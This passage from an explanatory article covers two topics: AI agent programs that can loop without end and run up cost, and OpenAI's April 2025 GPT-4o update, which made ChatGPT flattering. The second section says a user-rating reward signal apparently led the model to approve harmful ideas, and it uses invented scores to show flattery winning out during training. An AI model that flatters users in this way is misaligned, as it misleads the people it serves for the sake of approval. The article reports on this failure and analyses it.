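The program stops when the model no longer asks for a tool, and usually that happens soon. But nothing in the code makes it happen. Suppose that after each call the model asks for another search with probability $p$, independently of what came before. The average number of calls is then $1/(1-p)$, and the chance of more than 20 calls is $p^{20}$:

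| Chance of another request | Average number of calls | Chance of more than 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | About one in a million |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 99% | 100 | 82% |
| 100% | No end | 100% |

A developer who tests the program on a few easy questions sees only the case in the first row. The other rows apply when a search keeps failing or the model gets into a loop, because each repetition in the conversation can raise $p$.

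The code could also loop until someone shuts it down if the model calls any tool other than web search. The program then returns to step 1 without adding anything to the conversation, so the model receives the same input as before. At a temperature of zero, it will normally make the same call again.

Long runs are disproportionately expensive because the model processes the whole conversation on every call. If the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, 20 calls process 210,000 tokens and 200 calls process about 20 million. The program may eventually stop with an error when the conversation becomes too long for the model, but by then the developer has paid for all the calls.

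With a fixed limit, the program counts its calls to the model and stops at, say, 20, whatever the model returns. But the limit has to cover the right loop. If a developer limits an agent to 20 calls per attempt, but another part of the program starts a new attempt whenever the result fails a check, the number of attempts is still unlimited. Loops that retry after a failure were the most common type in the study, with 17 of the 68. An assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, responds to an empty reply by adding a request for "a real output" and calling the model again, with no limit on retries.

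Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven loops that their detection program had missed, and they looked for missed loops only in the 264 projects where it had already flagged something. The figure counts projects that could get stuck in a loop. The researchers didn't observe these projects in use, so it doesn't show how often this has happened or what it cost.

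### A flattering update traced to its training

A system's maker can sometimes trace a failure further than outsiders can. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, users had complained that the chatbot was so flattering and compliant that it sometimes approved of harmful ideas. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

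OpenAI published its own explanation the following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

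A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the training program scores two possible answers:

| | Main reward | User rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

*Invented scores.*

Training favours the honest answer at 10% and the flattering one at 40%. It can favour flattery even when the ratings accurately record what users liked at the time, because that isn't always what helps them.

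Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like a model is also poorly suited to detecting flattery, because it has the same weakness as the ratings.

This is much better evidence of a cause than the court cases or the Gemini screenshots. OpenAI knew what it had changed, and the old model flattered users less, so the update as a whole must have caused the increase. The role of the ratings is less certain, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. To separate their effects, it would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change. Outsiders can't do this because they don't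 have the ratings or the training program.

Flattery persists even though a likely cause is known. Engadget reports that in October 2026, OpenAI adjusted the version of GPT-6 for its free and cheapest plans to reduce flattery, without claiming to have eliminated it. In the analysis relayed by UA.News, researchers repeated old tests for 50 behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, but three had become more pronounced, including approving of users' preferences.
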